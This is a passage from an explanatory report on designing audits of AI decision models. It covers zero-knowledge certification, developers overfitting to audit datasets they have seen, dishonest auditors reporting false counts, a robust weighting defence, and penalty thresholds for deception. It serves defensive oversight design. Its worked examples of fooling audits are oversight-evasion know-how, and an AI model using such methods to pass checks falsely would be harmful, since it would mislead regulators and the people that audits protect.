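The share of altered answers roughly doubles because the required margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven settings, so the developer in the calculation had to remove the whole gap instead of half. A developer that accepted a 50% chance of failing could alter about the same share as before. The protocol is still useful because it forces a dishonest developer to either alter more answers or risk failing.

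The retrieval itself is fast. Excluding the initial set-up, each request takes about a millisecond for a 128-kilobyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gigabyte table. Running the model on 2,000 cases instead of 400 probably adds the most computation.

Godinot and colleagues point out that the larger set must itself be representative. If it contains no applicants who come through a broker, the audit can't show how the model treats those applicants, even if the questions are hidden.

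### What a zero-knowledge proof can certify

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. In an audit, the statement is typically that the model behind a published commitment gets a particular score on a particular dataset. The developer can also attach a proof to each later decision, showing that the decision came from the audited model. This prevents the developer from passing the audit with one model and deploying another.

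The proof covers only the dataset in the statement. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model could be over 99 per cent accurate on an audit dataset that its developer had seen in advance, but less than 30 per cent accurate on new cases from the same population. A proof of the first figure would still be valid. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this. Several schemes did not specify when the developer would see the audit data, or suggested using public datasets.

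Their remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws new cases at random. The developer then proves its score on those cases. Suppose the rule allows an error rate of 10 per cent. With 10,000 cases, the auditor could accept a measured rate of up to 12 per cent and would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting a model with a true rate above 14 per cent. With 40,000 cases, the 12 and 14 per cent limits fall to 11 and 12 per cent. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving fairness, instead keeps the dataset secret from the developer, which also lets the auditor reuse it for other models.

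Neither approach shows that the auditor's cases represent the target population. The lender in the first section could prove its ratio for past applicants, but that would not establish the ratio for next year's applicants. In a similar example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a proof establishes that a bank's approved credit-risk model produced the scores, but the auditor must separately check where the approved inputs came from and whether the proved statement is what the rule requires. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset and excludes cases where the developer makes up or replaces records.

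People could digitally sign their own records, an idea that Luck and colleagues raise for training data but leave to future work. Signatures on evaluation data would show that the records were genuine, but the developer could still leave out some people's records.

Proofs also require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). For models of this size, a secure enclave is a more practical way to show which one ran.

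### When one of several auditors may be dishonest

A regulator could rely less on the developer's data by combining cases from several auditors, such as hospitals, employers and charities. They don't need to share their records. For the parity gap, each auditor i can report how many people it tested from each group (A_i and B_i) and how many of them got a favourable decision (a_i and b_i). The combined gap is

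Σa_i / ΣA_i − Σb_i / ΣB_i

This gives the same result as one audit of everyone's cases. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not, because an auditor with ten people from group B would count as much as one with a thousand.

An auditor working for the developer could report false numbers. Suppose the honest auditors find favourable decisions for 1,200 of 3,000 people in group A and 600 of 3,000 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the developer's auditor then reports another 1,000 people in group B, all with favourable decisions, group B's rate rises to 40 per cent and the gap disappears. The other auditors can't check this claim without seeing that auditor's cases.

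*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which auditors work in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each. Every honest auditor compares each new report with earlier reports from the auditor who sent it. A report that is S standard deviations from what those earlier reports predict gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)². For example, if an auditor has so far found favourable decisions for 40 per cent of group A, 150 new cases from that group should produce about 60 favourable decisions, with a standard deviation of 6. A report of 78 is three standard deviations too high, so it gets a weight of one sixteenth.

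They tested the method on a language model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Each audit had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, and the model was always unfair by the audit's standard, which allowed a gap of 5 points:

| How the audit combines reports | Audits that wrongly cleared the model | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adds all the counts | 97% | 15.8 points |
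| Takes the median rate for each group | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Averages the rates after dropping the highest and lowest fifth | 41% | 9.0 points |
| Weights reports by consistency with each auditor's history | 3% | 3.4 points |

The median and the trimmed average do badly because they give unusual results little or no weight. A hospital with unusual patients may honestly get unusual results, and its cases may be the ones that make the audit representative. The new method wrongly cleared only models close to the limit. With 19 dishonest auditors, it cleared a model with a 6.3-point gap in 20 per cent of audits.

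Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and that the honest auditors' cases together make up the target population. The method relies on changes in an auditor's reports, so it would be less likely to catch false numbers that stayed consistent from the start. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking each auditor to commit to its cases and then inspecting a few at random.

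### Penalties

Detection doesn't have to be certain if the penalty is large enough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies how AI agents report to one another, gives a condition that also suits developers. Suppose a developer gains V if a false report succeeds and loses L if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability p. If honest and false reports cost the same to prepare, lying doesn't pay when

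p(V + L) ≥ V, or L ≥ V(1 − p)/p

With 20 control questions that the developer does not recognise, the penalty would have to be about 9.5 times the developer's gain if it altered 0.5 per cent of the answers, but only 0.56 times the gain if it altered 5 per cent. Better detection therefore lets a regulator use smaller penalties, which are easier to impose.

deVadoss proves that quadrupling the penalty for misdeclaring the mix of uses halves the upper limit on how much failure the declaration can hide. In the simulated worlds described earlier, that limit is about 4.9 percentage points at a penalty weight of 10 and 0.5 points at a weight of 1,000.

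The Reuters documents describe a penalty that worked. Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers there. The fine was for the ads, not for misleading data, but a regulator could set a penalty for false data on the same principle.

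A heavy penalty for every error would discourage developers from reporting their own mistakes. If a company in Facebook's position expected the same fine for an accidental omission as for a deliberate one, it would have a reason to keep quiet about the accident. The regulator could instead require a correction and a new test when a developer promptly reports a mistake, and keep the large penalty for cases where there is evidence of intent. Intent is harder to prove, which lowers p, so the penalty for deliberate deception would have to be higher to deter it.
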